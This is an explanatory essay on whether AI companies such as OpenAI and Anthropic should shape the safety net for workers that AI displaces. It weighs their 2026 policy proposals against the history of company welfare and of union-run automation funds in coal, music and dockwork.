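# When the companies that displace workers design the social safety net

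## Company welfare, public insurance and jobs lost to AI

Company welfare is support that employers choose to give their workers, such as pensions, housing, medical care or a share of the profits. Public insurance is support that people are legally required to pay into and entitled to draw on. Industrial countries have used both to protect workers, in changing proportions, since the late nineteenth century. In 2026, companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) joined the long-running debate over the balance between them. Several expect their products to eliminate jobs and have begun to publish plans for the people who lose them, including public wealth funds, gifts of company shares and new taxes.

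The leaders of AI companies disagree about the scale of job loss. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate roughly half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) cites his forecast as a reason to look at payroll records. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, expected more job loss by now than has happened.

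People outside AI companies are also writing plans. *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), from Brookings, a Washington research institute, offers policymakers a four-part framework. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that uncertainty about the pace of job loss does not justify waiting. According to Irwin and Brown's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, wants to prioritize spending AI revenue on creating jobs in caregiving, education and public services over cash payments for lost jobs.

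An AI company's plan differs from others because the company has a stake in how fast automation spreads, how heavily it is taxed and whether voters tolerate it. A firm-authored social contract is a plan for who owes what to workers and citizens, written by a company with a stake in the outcome, whoever ends up paying for it. The stake does not make the plan a bad one, and it also gives the company a reason to see the problem early and perhaps to put money into solving it.

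### Displacement, the safety net and two ways to build it

Displacement is the loss of a job, or of demand for a kind of work, to a machine or software. A booking clerk is displaced, for example, when the hotel hands its reservations to a chatbot. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) defines displaced workers differently, as people aged 20 and over who lost or left a job because the plant or company closed or moved, there was too little work, or the employer abolished the position or shift. By that count, employers displaced 7.4 million people from 2023 to 2025, up from 6.3 million in the previous survey period. Of the 3.3 million who had held the job for at least three years, about two-thirds were working again in January 2026. Among those re-employed who had moved from one full-time job to another and reported their pay, about half earned as much as before.

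The social safety net is the set of programs that support people who lose income through unemployment, illness, disability or old age. A laid-off clerk, for example, receives a weekly unemployment payment.

Social insurance is one way to build that net. It is a public program, set in law and funded by compulsory contributions or taxes, that pays benefits as a right. For example, a retired cleaner draws a Social Security pension after decades of payroll tax, and a formula sets the amount. *Rationality & Welfare*, Schlabach's history of American debates from 1875 to 1935, traces the idea to the reformers' wish to replace official discretion with objective qualifications. Germany went furthest in the 1880s, with compulsory coverage, contributions from employers and workers, and some state money. Denmark paid old-age pensions entirely from the treasury in the 1890s but kept tests of means and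 character, so an official still had to judge each applicant.

Company welfare, which historians also call welfare capitalism, consists of benefits, job security and forms of representation that an employer provides voluntarily and controls. A free gym membership is one example. The Encyclopedia of Chicago's *Welfare Capitalism* describes how the McCormick Harvesting Machine Company hired a "social secretary" in 1901, who organized Sunday outings, an operetta and a loan fund for employees. The company wanted to bind workers to the firm and, above all, to keep unions out. Many modern benefits fall between company welfare and public insurance. An American employer can choose whether to offer a pension, but if it does, federal law governs how it must treat the money.

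### A short timeline

The American record, which supplies most of the evidence on company welfare, runs roughly as follows.

- Late 1800s: some employers build company towns, such as Pullman near Chicago, and a few start pension plans.
- 1920s: company welfare reaches its peak.
- 1930s: the Great Depression shrinks it.
- 1935: Congress passes the Social Security Act, which creates federal old-age insurance and backs state unemployment insurance, and the National Labor Relations Act, which bans company unions.
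- After 1945: employer benefits revive and spread, with the retailer Sears, Roebuck in the lead.
- 1974: the Employee Retirement Income Security Act sets legal standards for private pensions.

### What the data show about AI and jobs

National figures for late 2026 show no wave of job loss. American employers shed 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of over 90,000, but unemployment was 4.0 percent, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier (Carbonaro, 2026, *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*). The effect seems to be on hiring. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, found no economy-wide displacement. But between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10 percent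 in the rest, leaving the exposed group 19 percent smaller than if it had kept pace. Experienced workers showed no such gap. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations because people there take longer to find work, not because they lose jobs faster. In Denmark, *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) followed firms that first used AI in 2023. By late 2025, their employment had fallen 11 percent further behind its earlier path than that of non-adopters. The gap came entirely from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, and from reduced hiring.

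How much of this was caused by AI is still in dispute. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors call their findings descriptive, and the gap they find shrinks once they control for education. Fairlie and Wu looked for a jump in unemployment among new graduates in summer 2026 and found none. The rate at which people leave unemployment has fallen since mid-2023, and Borovičková and Macaluso's *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026) attributes at most about a third of that fall to workers in highly exposed occupations. The research that Irwin and Brown describe puts white-collar employment 1.5 million below its pre-pandemic trend, but the researchers say that higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic hiring may explain part of the shortfall. Employers blamed AI for 28 percent of the job cuts they announced in November, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says*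 (2026), but the investor Marc Andreessen, whom Fairlie and Wu quote, thinks AI has been a convenient scapegoat. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) concludes that payroll data through early 2026 cannot distinguish a technology that is spreading slowly from one that has no effect.

A scheme that pays "workers displaced by AI" needs a way to identify them, and no official statistic provides one. The Bureau of Labor Statistics sorts displaced workers by closure, slack work and abolished positions, and AI could have caused any of these or none. Its survey also leaves out graduates whose first job never opened, although the evidence of an effect is strongest for them. Researchers instead estimate how exposed jobs are to AI. One of the measures Brynjolfsson and colleagues use comes from GPT-4's ratings of work tasks, in a study by a team that included OpenAI researchers. Another comes from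 Anthropic's record of how people use its model Claude. Their result holds under other measures, so there is no sign that the source skewed it. Still, a benefit based on such a measure would depend on data from the companies that make the AI.

### Writing, paying, running and ending

Arguments about "corporate" and "public" provision often fail to distinguish four powers: to write a scheme's rules, to pay for it, to run it day to day and to end it. One party can hold all four, or they can be split among several. The early schemes that Schlabach describes show that many combinations are possible.

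| Scheme | Who wrote the rules | Who paid | Who ran it | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US railroad relief departments, 1890s | The railroad | Workers and the railroad | The railroad | The railroad |
| German social insurance, 1880s | The legislature | Workers, employers and the state | Public insurance bodies | The legislature |
| English accident compensation, 1897 | Parliament | Employers | Each employer | Parliament |
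| Massachusetts savings-bank insurance, 1907 | The state legislature | People who chose to buy it | Savings banks and the state | The state legislature |

The English law gave injured workers a right to payment on a fixed scale but did not require employers to insure themselves, so a worker could have a valid claim against a bankrupt firm that could not pay it. The Massachusetts scheme had state backing, but joining was voluntary. By 1926 it had only about 50,000 policies in force, bought largely by the thriftier workers who needed it least.

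It is also hard to tell who pays for a benefit, because the party that hands over the money may not bear the cost. An employer can fund a pension by holding wages down, so that the workers pay for it without owning it.

Of the four powers, the power to end a scheme usually matters most to the people who rely on it. If a company proposes a fund that taxes will pay for and a government will run, it may shape the first draft, but afterwards it can only lobby, like everyone else. A company that hands out its own money on its own terms holds all four powers and can stop when it likes. But the company's own scheme may arrive years sooner, which matters a good deal to somebody out of work now.

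### Four questions to ask of any scheme

It is hard to judge a benefit's worth from its size without knowing whom it covers, whether it lasts, how it restricts people's freedom, and who has a say in its rules, including the power to object without losing the benefit. Voluntary schemes tend to miss the people at greatest risk, as Massachusetts found. Benefits especially need to last through a slump, when more people need them and the payer has less to give. A benefit can restrict freedom through rules, as at Pullman, where company inspectors fined tenants for untidy housekeeping, or by tying workers to jobs they cannot afford to leave. William Willoughby, a government labor expert, preferred voluntary plans to compulsory ones in 1898, but he found it intolerable that employers' schemes often gave departing workers no right to benefits they had helped to fund.

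The answers can conflict. Compulsory public insurance achieves wide coverage by removing the choice to stay out. A generous employer may protect its own staff better than any law does, but do nothing for everyone else.

### How far the historical analogy goes

Employers in the 1890s and 1920s provided for their own workers and, according to the Encyclopedia of Chicago, wanted lower turnover, loyalty, sobriety and no unions in return. AI companies mostly do not employ the people their products may displace. In November 2026 consumer-goods makers announced 16,807 job cuts, the most of any American industry, and insurers announced their highest monthly total on record, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*, the monthly count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. The firm's Andy Challenger said the companies now citing AI for job cuts include such businesses,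 "not just technology companies". An AI developer gains nothing from the loyalty of an insurer's claims clerk. There are exceptions, such as Amazon, which builds AI models and employs more than a million people.

One large part of the historical explanation does not apply to jobs lost to AI. Employers had a practical reason to keep their promises because they needed the same workers the next year, and workers could respond to a broken promise by quitting, slowing down or striking. Displaced people cannot put that pressure on a company that never employed them. An AI company may still want something from them indirectly, such as public tolerance, lighter regulation or a tax it finds acceptable. These motives may prove strong, but they weaken once the political pressure passes.

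Other parts of the history of company welfare apply better to jobs lost to AI. A benefit funded by one company's profits depends on those profits, whether or not the recipient works there. Rules written by an interested party deserve as much scrutiny now as they did then. A private scheme can also weaken support for a public one even when the recipients are not the company's employees.

The historical cases people remember can also mislead. Pullman is famous because it ended in a bitter strike in 1894, while plans that paid modest benefits for decades left fewer stories. A case can show that a mechanism is possible and under what conditions it worked, but not how likely an AI company is to behave the same way. Nor can anyone rerun the 1930s without company welfare to see what public insurance would have looked like.

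## What AI companies have offered so far

OpenAI published a plan for an economy changed by AI in April 2026, and Anthropic followed in June. Both plans rely mostly on government to act, through new taxes, larger benefits and publicly owned investments. The companies have committed their own money mainly to research and fellowships. OpenAI has also discussed giving the US government some of its shares, which would be a far larger gift, but no agreement had become public by early December.

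### OpenAI's twenty ideas

OpenAI's plan, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), contains twenty ideas in 13 pages. The newsletter that announced it, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, lists each idea in one line. Eleven of the ideas concern the economy, and the other nine mostly concern safety, such as audits of powerful models. OpenAI called the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and invited others to improve or challenge them.

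The best-known idea is a public wealth fund, an investment fund that the public owns and whose returns go to citizens or public services. Gardels reproduces OpenAI's description of it in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. The fund would buy long-term assets in AI companies and in other firms that use AI, and it could pay the returns directly to citizens, including people who own no shares. OpenAI did not specify where the starting money would come from, writing only that policymakers and AI companies should work that out together. The source of the money determines who bears the cost. If Congress filled the fund with tax money, the fund would buy shares in AI companies, and the companies would lose only what they paid in tax. If the companies donated shares, their existing shareholders would pay.

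OpenAI also wants to shift taxation toward capital and the gains from AI. Taxes on wages fund most of Social Security, so a lasting fall in wages would leave the program short of money. The paper includes higher taxes on corporate income and capital gains (the profit from selling an asset), and possibly a tax on companies that replace workers with automated systems. It gives no rates, and a tax on automated labor would lack official statistics to rely on, as would a benefit for displaced workers.

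OpenAI would first make existing safety-net programs work properly, including unemployment insurance, food assistance and Social Security. It would then add cash, training and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of workers who have had to take lower-paid jobs. This added support would expand automatically when disruption from AI passed set thresholds, without waiting for Congress to pass an emergency bill. Much depends on these thresholds, but OpenAI's summary includes no numbers for them. OpenAI separately proposes portable benefits, which would let workers keep health insurance, retirement savings and training as they move between jobs. Many Americans get health insurance through their employer and can lose it along with the job.

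Some of OpenAI's ideas depend on the employers that buy AI. "Efficiency dividends" would turn productivity gains into better benefits, higher pay or shorter hours. An insurer whose clerks now process claims much faster might give them Fridays off. OpenAI proposes no way to make the insurer do this, and the insurer could lay off some of the clerks instead. OpenAI also wants workers to have formal input into how their employer uses AI.

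OpenAI has proposed a "right to AI", which would treat access to AI as essential infrastructure, with affordable service and training for everybody. OpenAI sells that access, so if the government subsidized it, some of the money would probably go to OpenAI.

The plan leaves out the size of the wealth fund, who would govern it, when it would start and what OpenAI itself would put in. OpenAI does warn in the paper that the gains could concentrate in "a small number of firms like OpenAI", as quoted by The Decoder. In *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, Salvaggio (2026) treats the paper as promotion and points out that it appeared while OpenAI faced rising competition and an upcoming public share sale. Gardels is also wary of the company's self-interest but thinks the plan deserves serious attention because politicians had produced nothing as comprehensive.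 Vagueness is normal in a paper meant to start a debate, but it means that, apart from a small grant program, OpenAI has made no promise that anyone could hold it to.

### From basic income to a share of the companies

Altman used to favor basic income, a regular cash payment to everybody whether or not they work, and helped pay for a large American trial of it. His more recent proposals are about ownership. One that Gardels describes would tax companies above a certain valuation at 2.5 percent of their market value each year and collect the tax in shares. A fund that kept those shares would own nearly 5 percent of each company after two years and more than a fifth after ten.

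A smaller offer has reached the government. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* summarizes a July 2026 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had discussed handing over 5 percent of its shares, worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation. Altman proposed that every leading American developer contribute the same share to a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. The *Financial Times* described the talks as conceptual and said a deal might require an act of Congress.

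The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* dates Altman's first approach about the idea to 2025. In June 2026, he said that everyone should have the chance of "a meaningful share in the prosperity AI creates" (O'Brien, 2026). By then he had two very different negotiating partners.

Senator Bernie Sanders announced a compulsory version on June 2. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would take half the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax payable in shares, giving the public dividends, voting rights and board seats (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Sanders's office valued the fund at $7 trillion and estimated that it could pay every American $1,000 a year. The Next Web adds that the government could use its votes to block decisions it considered harmful, and that most observers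 thought the bill unlikely to pass.

President Donald Trump said three days later that a public stake "would be a beautiful thing". Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reports that he has in mind voluntary stakes that would give the government a direct cut of the companies, and that people in the industry who like the idea have talked of 1 to 5 percent. Altman's figure is at the top of that range and a tenth of Sanders's. The political difference is at least as large as the financial one, because Sanders's bill would give the public a say in how the companies behave, whereas a holding of a few percent would bring mostly income.

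Both versions have opponents. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, warned that nationalization would speed up a fusion of corporations and government. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a free-market group, told Reuters (*Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms*, 2026) that a government that owned shares would care more about its investment than the public interest.

Executives at Microsoft and Meta "turned a cold shoulder" to the idea, according to *Trump officials discussed structuring government equity stakes in AI companies*, a June 2026 news report. Tom's Hardware wrote that none of Google, Meta and Anthropic had indicated that they would take part. It is unclear from the reports whether OpenAI's gift is conditional on its rivals matching it. If it is, their refusal would end the gift.

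### Anthropic's three levels of unemployment

Anthropic's plan is much more detailed. Its Economic Policy Framework (Anthropic, 2026) matches policies to three levels of unemployment: about 5 percent, about 10 percent and an unprecedented level. As groundwork for all three, Anthropic wants better statistics on AI and jobs, a small government unit to track the effects, and modern systems for paying unemployment insurance, because many states' old systems were overwhelmed during the pandemic.

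The 5 percent level resembles today's economy, so its measures are the ones Anthropic wants now. The main one is a capital account for every American, an investment account that people could draw on to retrain or move for work. Congress has already created something similar for children, called Trump Accounts. The White House's *Landmark Dell Gift Supercharges Trump Accounts for America’s Kids* (2025) explains that contributions could begin on July 4, 2026, with a general limit of $5,000 per child per year, and that the law allows only funds that track the overall US stock market. Anthropic would extend the accounts to young adults and workers in exposed occupations, and eventually to all working-age adults. It would also let the accounts receive equity in AI companies. Funds that track the whole market already hold Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, so this change would matter most for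 developers not yet listed on a stock exchange, which in mid-2026 included OpenAI and Anthropic itself.

Anthropic admits that the accounts would do nothing for people who lose their jobs soon, because investments take years to grow. For these workers it proposes government-funded wage insurance. If a paralegal earning $60,000 lost that job and took another at $45,000, the wage insurance described in Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would pay the whole difference of $15,000 a year. The framework limits both the amount and the duration but does not specify the limits. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman et al., 2024), which Anthropic cites, found that the American version raised employment and paid for itself through lower unemployment benefits and higher income tax. Anthropic notes that evidence from Canada and Germany is less encouraging.

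Another proposal at this level is a multi-year tax credit for companies that adopt AI and move their workers into substantially different roles instead of dismissing them. Anthropic acknowledges that such credits invite fraud and can keep unproductive firms in business. It also suggests making licensed occupations easier to enter and offering grants for training that leads to jobs with particular employers.

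At 10 percent unemployment, Anthropic would concentrate on unemployment insurance. A program from 1970 already extends benefits in states with high unemployment, but it often starts late and unevenly, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. Anthropic would consider making the extension automatic and uniform across states. People who had used up their benefits, and new entrants to the workforce who could not find work after a documented search, would receive monthly payments for basic needs. Anthropic would also support regulation to slow displacement if it applied to every company. It argues that a company that held back alone would lose its market to the others.

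This order of events leaves a gap for young people who cannot find a first job, the group for whom the evidence of an effect is strongest. Anthropic would not offer them payments until unemployment reached about 10 percent, more than double the rate in late 2026. Windfall Trust's newsletter *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* also criticizes the use of the unemployment rate as the signal. People who give up looking for work are no longer counted as unemployed, so the rate shows the damage late and understates it. Hiring figures might serve better. Anthropic also advises governments to watch wages, underemployment and labor force participation.

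Anthropic is least sure about the highest level. The company's summary of its proposals, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, lists basic income, sovereign wealth funds and shared equity as possibilities, with new taxes to pay for them. Some of the earlier measures would then have to end. Anthropic reasons that programs that tie income to employment help in a temporary slump but could do harm in an economy with permanently less work.

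### Who would pay for Anthropic's plan

Anthropic has said it is willing to help fund the responses it recommends, "including those that are not traditionally financed by private firms". Amodei wrote that the company intends to provide "substantial financial backing". Neither statement gives an amount for any benefit. Windfall Trust concludes that the plan ultimately relies on government money, and adds that Anthropic has not promised the public any of its equity. It says a gift of shares when the company goes public would be good evidence of whether the plan is a commitment or just talk.

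Amodei's essay goes a little further on taxes. If AI permanently lowers the demand for labor, he suggests a basic income, which could be financed by taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. He does not define "relevant companies", which could mean AI developers, the chipmakers that supply them, or every insurer that automates its claims desk. Each reading would put the cost on different people, and a higher capital gains tax would reach investors with no connection to AI. An earlier list of policy ideas from Anthropic raised the possibility of taxing AI consumption to pay for worker training, and in June 2026 Reuters reported that the company was exploring a "digital dividend", payments to Americans funded by taxes on the AI sector.

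AI companies might not bear the cost of taxes imposed on them. A developer might pass a tax on by charging its customers more, and those customers might then raise their own prices. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) says that evidence is lacking on who would ultimately pay, and offers funding for research on the question.

### The money already committed

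That research fund is the largest sum either company has firmly committed. Anthropic announced $200 million for it in June, along with $150 million for a national fellowship program for people early in their careers. The fund will mostly make grants of $5 million to $30 million to universities, research institutes and experienced nonprofits, enough for about 7 to 40 projects. Anthropic wants them to run large trials of the policies in its framework and of some bolder ones, such as guaranteed jobs and long-lasting cash payments that people could live on.

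Some displaced workers could therefore receive money from an AI company as participants in an experiment. But if the whole fund went to payments of $1,000 a month, it would support fewer than 17,000 people for a year, a tiny share of the millions whom American employers displace. The fund could still do more good than its size suggests if it showed which programs work before a government had to choose among them in a hurry.

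OpenAI's program is much smaller. It offers people working on the company's policy ideas fellowships and research grants of up to $100,000, and up to $1 million in credits for using its models. The credits cost OpenAI less than their face value and get researchers to use its products.

### Who writes, pays for, runs and can end each offer

The table applies the four powers to each offer as the companies describe it. "Undecided" means that the company's proposal would allow several answers.

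| Offer | Who writes the rules | Who pays | Who runs it | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | | | |
| Public wealth fund | Congress | Undecided | A public fund | Congress |
| Taxes on capital and perhaps automated labor | Congress | Investors and companies | Tax authorities | Congress |
| Automatic safety net | Congress and the states | Taxpayers | Public agencies | Congress and the states |
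| Portable benefits | Congress and the states | Undecided | Undecided | Congress and the states |
| Right to AI | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Efficiency dividends | Each employer | Each employer | Each employer | Each employer |
| Worker voice | Each employer, unless a law requires it | Each employer | Each employer | Each employer, unless a law requires it |
| 5 percent stake (reported talks) | Government and AI companies | AI companies' shareholders | A public fund | Either side before a deal, Congress afterwards |
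| Research grants and credits | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI and grant recipients | OpenAI |
| **Anthropic** | | | | |
| Wider capital accounts | Congress | Taxpayers and donors | The Treasury | Congress |
| Wage insurance, longer unemployment insurance, basic-needs payments | Congress and the states | Taxpayers | Public agencies | Congress and the states |
| Tax credits for keeping workers | Congress | Taxpayers | Employers that claim them | Congress |
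| Basic income or digital dividend | Congress | AI companies, other companies or investors | Public agencies | Congress |
| Research fund and fellowships | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic and the organizations it funds | Anthropic |

Eight of the 14 offers are requests to the state. For these, the companies have drafted an outline, and lawmakers would have to write the rules, find the money and run the program. No AI company could cancel such benefits, but they do not exist until a legislature acts, and recommending them costs a company almost nothing.

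Three of the offers are gifts. OpenAI and Anthropic can end their research programs, except for money already awarded. OpenAI could not take back the 5 percent stake after transferring the shares, but the shares' value would still depend on the company's performance.

Efficiency dividends and worker voice depend on the goodwill of other employers unless a law backs them. Anthropic's argument about slowing displacement also applies here. An insurer that shares its productivity gains with its clerks has less left for cutting prices than a rival that keeps the gains. Some employers will share anyway, perhaps to retain skilled staff, but the clerks most at risk of displacement have the least power to demand a share. Anthropic writes that voluntary action by companies "isn't a substitute" for government rules that hold them all to the same standard.

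### Where the offers stood in December 2026

As far as public reports show, Congress had not enacted any of the companies' proposals or Sanders's bill by early December 2026. The closest program in force was Trump Accounts, which Congress had created before either company published its plan. The U.S. Treasury announced in *Treasury and IRS to Accept Philanthropic Stock Contributions for Trump Accounts* that donors could give large blocks of publicly traded shares to children's accounts. An AI company with listed shares could make such a gift without a new law.

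Neither company's grant program had named a recipient by the summer. OpenAI had received more than 400 responses when it closed its inbox on June 9, and it was still reviewing candidates at that point. Anthropic opened applications to its research fund on July 22. Neither company has publicly withdrawn an offer, though the share talks had not produced a deal when reports of them stopped in July.

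The case for urgency has weakened a little, partly because of Anthropic's own evidence. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Peter McCrory, an economist at the company, saw no significant impact of AI on the US labor market so far. Anthropic responds that governments should start the capital accounts before any disruption is visible, because money invested early has longer to grow.

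## Who a company's promise covers

A company benefit covers only the scheme's members, and its rules set who can join and what ends their membership. The exit rules matter more for displaced workers, because most company schemes end membership when a worker loses the job. For example, if a pension requires twenty years' service, a lathe operator replaced by a machine in year nineteen gets nothing from it.

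### Company welfare at its widest

Even at its peak in the late 1920s, company welfare left most workers out. *Did American Welfare Capitalists Breach their Implicit Contracts?* (Moriguchi 2003) estimates that by the end of the decade, at least 400 workplaces belonging to about 200 firms offered a comprehensive set of programs. These workplaces employed roughly 1.5 million people, or 15 percent of American production workers. Many other employers offered one or two benefits, so the share of workers with at least one benefit was higher.

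Large workplaces were more likely than small ones to offer benefits. In a 1928 survey of 6,085 workplaces, reproduced by Moriguchi, 28 percent of those with more than 250 workers had a pension plan, 23 percent a housing plan and 20 percent a savings plan. For smaller workplaces, all three figures were 6 percent or lower. Group life insurance differed much less, at 47 percent of large workplaces and 36 percent of small ones. This may be because a small firm could buy life insurance at a known yearly price, whereas a pension is a promise to pay someone in thirty years, when the firm may no longer exist.

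At firms with programs, how much a worker got depended on length of service. General Electric, one of the more generous employers of the period, gave one week of paid vacation after three years of unbroken service and two weeks after ten. Only workers with at least five years of service received its yearly supplement of 5 percent of wages. Employers also kept the right to disqualify individual workers.

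General Motors had a savings and investment plan whose main benefit workers forfeited if they withdrew their money early or lost their jobs. Of the employees in the plan in 1928, 82 percent never received that benefit. The forfeited money went back to the company, which made a profit on the plan in 1933 and 1935. The rules thus excluded workers who needed cash or were laid off during the Depression. Coverage could also depend on rank. The pension and separation allowance that General Motors introduced in 1940 covered only salaried staff.

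The survey counts workplaces rather than workers, so it doesn't show how many women or Black workers qualified. Many women left factory work when they married, sometimes because their employer insisted, and most Black workers in northern factories had arrived only during or after the First World War. Even if it didn't mention sex or race, a rule that required ten or twenty years of unbroken service would probably have excluded much of both groups.

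### People the payer never employed

Suppose an insurer buys a claims-processing system from an AI developer and lays off thirty clerks. A smaller insurer cannot match its lower prices and closes, and its clerks lose their jobs too. A graduate who would have started at either firm finds no opening. None of these people worked for the developer, and only the first thirty worked for the company that bought its system. Most people whom AI displaces will be in one of these positions.

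To cover them, a developer would have to define membership by something other than employment, such as occupation or time out of work. Company welfare programs have almost never done this, but some collective bargaining agreements have. Between 1946 and 1960, employers in several American industries that were replacing workers with machines agreed to pay into funds that also served people who no longer worked for them. Some were strictly displacement funds, in which firms that mechanized paid to compensate or retrain the affected workers. The largest, in coal, was a general welfare fund that had to adapt to mechanization as it happened.

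### A royalty on every ton of coal

Before 1946, coal companies deducted money from miners' pay for doctors whom the companies often chose for reasons other than skill. In 1945, according to e-WV, the online encyclopedia of West Virginia, the United Mine Workers asked for ten cents a ton to pay for medical care. The companies refused, then and again in 1946. The miners struck, President Truman seized the mines, and after a week of talks the union's president, John L. Lewis, signed an agreement with Julius Krug, the Secretary of the Interior. It created a fund paid for by a royalty of five cents on each ton of coal. The companies accepted a similar fund after they got their mines back. The royalty rose to 30 cents in 1950 and 40 cents in 1952.

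A charge per ton suited an industry that was replacing people with machines, because a ton cut by machine brought the fund as much money as a ton cut by hand. If the companies had paid per worker, the fund would have lost income with every miner they replaced.

A company trustee, a union trustee and a neutral trustee ran the fund. In practice the union had the most control. By 1952, according to Southern Exposure's *The Rise and Fall of the UMW Fund*, Lewis chaired the board and his close ally Josephine Roche held the neutral seat. But Lewis pointed out that the companies could still end the fund by refusing to renew the agreement when it expired.

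The fund gave large benefits to people whose labor the coal companies mostly no longer wanted. Its first old-age pension was $100 a month and went, Time reported, to a 62-year-old Wyoming miner who had first gone down a pit in 1895. The fund's doctors also searched the Appalachian coalfields for injured men, some of whom had been in bed for as long as twenty years, and sent them to leading rehabilitation centers. By the end of 1955 the fund had paid for the rehabilitation of 97,000 disabled miners, of whom about 6,500 went back to mining and 15,000 found work in other industries. In 1955 and 1956 it also opened ten hospitals in Kentucky, Virginia and West Virginia.

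### A royalty on records

In the 1920s and 1930s, many musicians in cinemas and radio stations lost their jobs to recorded sound. American copyright law did not entitle performers to payment when a station played their records. The American Federation of Musicians represented both the players who made records and the players whom records put out of work. Its members stopped recording in 1942. The record companies had stockpiled master discs and tried to hire musicians in Cuba and Mexico, but by the summer of 1943 their business was collapsing. Decca settled that September. It agreed to pay 2.5 percent of its gross sales into a fund, according to the fund's successor, the Music Performance Trust Fund (2022). RCA Victor and Columbia, the last big labels holding out, gave in late in 1944, after the union's president had turned down President Roosevelt's appeal to end the strike.

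The union controlled this first fund. It collected $4.5 million by 1947 and shared the money among its local branches, which put on free public concerts. Then Congress banned most payments from employers to unions, and the fund became illegal. A second strike, lasting eleven months, ended in 1948 with an agreement to create a trust under the joint oversight of the union and the record companies. A single trustee, Samuel Rosenbaum, ran it until 1970, as Wolf recounts in *Who Paid for All those Free Concerts…?*

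The new trust started with $270,000 in its first year, according to AFM Local 655's *A Brief History of the Music Performance Fund*. In 2004 it sponsored 11,000 performances and paid $10 million in wages, or about $900 per performance, shared among all the players. The trust still operates and pledged $150,000 for music scholarships in 2026.

The trust paid musicians to play free concerts, whether or not they had lost work to records. A cinema organist who had given up music when the talkies came would have got nothing. But because the trust aimed to keep an occupation going rather than compensate individuals for their losses, nobody had to prove who had lost work or why. Proving this would be a problem in a scheme for people displaced by AI.

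### Meatpackers and dockworkers

In 1959, while it was modernizing its plants, the meatpacking company Armour began financing a committee of company, union and neutral members. *Automation Fund Committee records*, the University of Wisconsin–Madison Libraries' catalog entry for papers through 1970, describes the committee's task as seeking remedies for the displacement of workers. That is a much looser commitment than a pension or a guaranteed wage.

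The bargain on the West Coast docks was explicit. The employers wanted to end work rules that the longshoremen's union had built up over decades. Each ship's hatch customarily had a crew of eight men, four of whom worked while four rested. Sling loads of many goods could not exceed 2,100 pounds, and dockworkers had to set cargo down on the pier and restack it before loading. Since the early 1950s the employers had offered to share the gains of mechanization in return for freedom to change how the work was done, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Industry, 1934-65* (1966). The two sides had trouble agreeing on what the employers were buying and at what price.

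The employers and the union settled in October 1960. Under the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), the employers' association would pay $5 million a year for five and a half years, which came to $29 million with the $1.5 million already collected. Employer and union trustees ran the fund jointly. The payment would not fall if less cargo crossed the docks, but it could fall by up to $13,650 for each day the men stopped work in breach of the agreement.

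In return the employers cut the minimum crew and brought in machines without union opposition. They agreed not to lay anyone off because of automation. The fund topped up pay when new methods, but not slack trade, reduced a man's hours. It also paid for early retirement, lump sums at normal retirement age, and extra death and disability benefits. If the money ran short, all benefits would shrink in proportion.

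As dock jobs disappeared, the agreement protected only the "present fully registered" longshoremen and clerks, minus those who left through ordinary attrition. Men without full registration had no claim, nor did anyone who might have become a longshoreman in 1965 but found that the docks needed fewer workers. An AI fund on this model would compensate an insurer's current clerks but not the graduates it might otherwise have hired.

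The money lasted because the Vietnam War kept the ports busy. When the contract ended in 1966, the fund still held $13 million. According to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, a local history, the union voted to pay it out as bonuses of $1,200 to each of 10,000 full-time longshoremen. The next contract dropped the guarantee of 35 hours' pay a week and raised the lump sum at retirement to $13,000. Shipping containers were only beginning to spread, so the guarantee ended before their widespread use could test it.

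### What the payments bought

Employers paid into these funds because a union could stop production or block a machine. The coal companies refused to pay a royalty until the strike of 1946. The record companies needed new recordings and could not get them. The dock employers could have paid nothing if they had left the work rules alone. Armour also shared control of its committee with a union, though there is less evidence on how that came about.

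Other things helped the miners. Wartime wage controls had pushed their union to ask for benefits in place of pay. Lewis accepted mechanization, which made a deal with him worth more to the companies. The first coal royalty came from an agreement between the union and the federal government, signed while the companies had lost control of their mines. The strike got the government to negotiate, but the miners may not have won a royalty in 1946 without its involvement.

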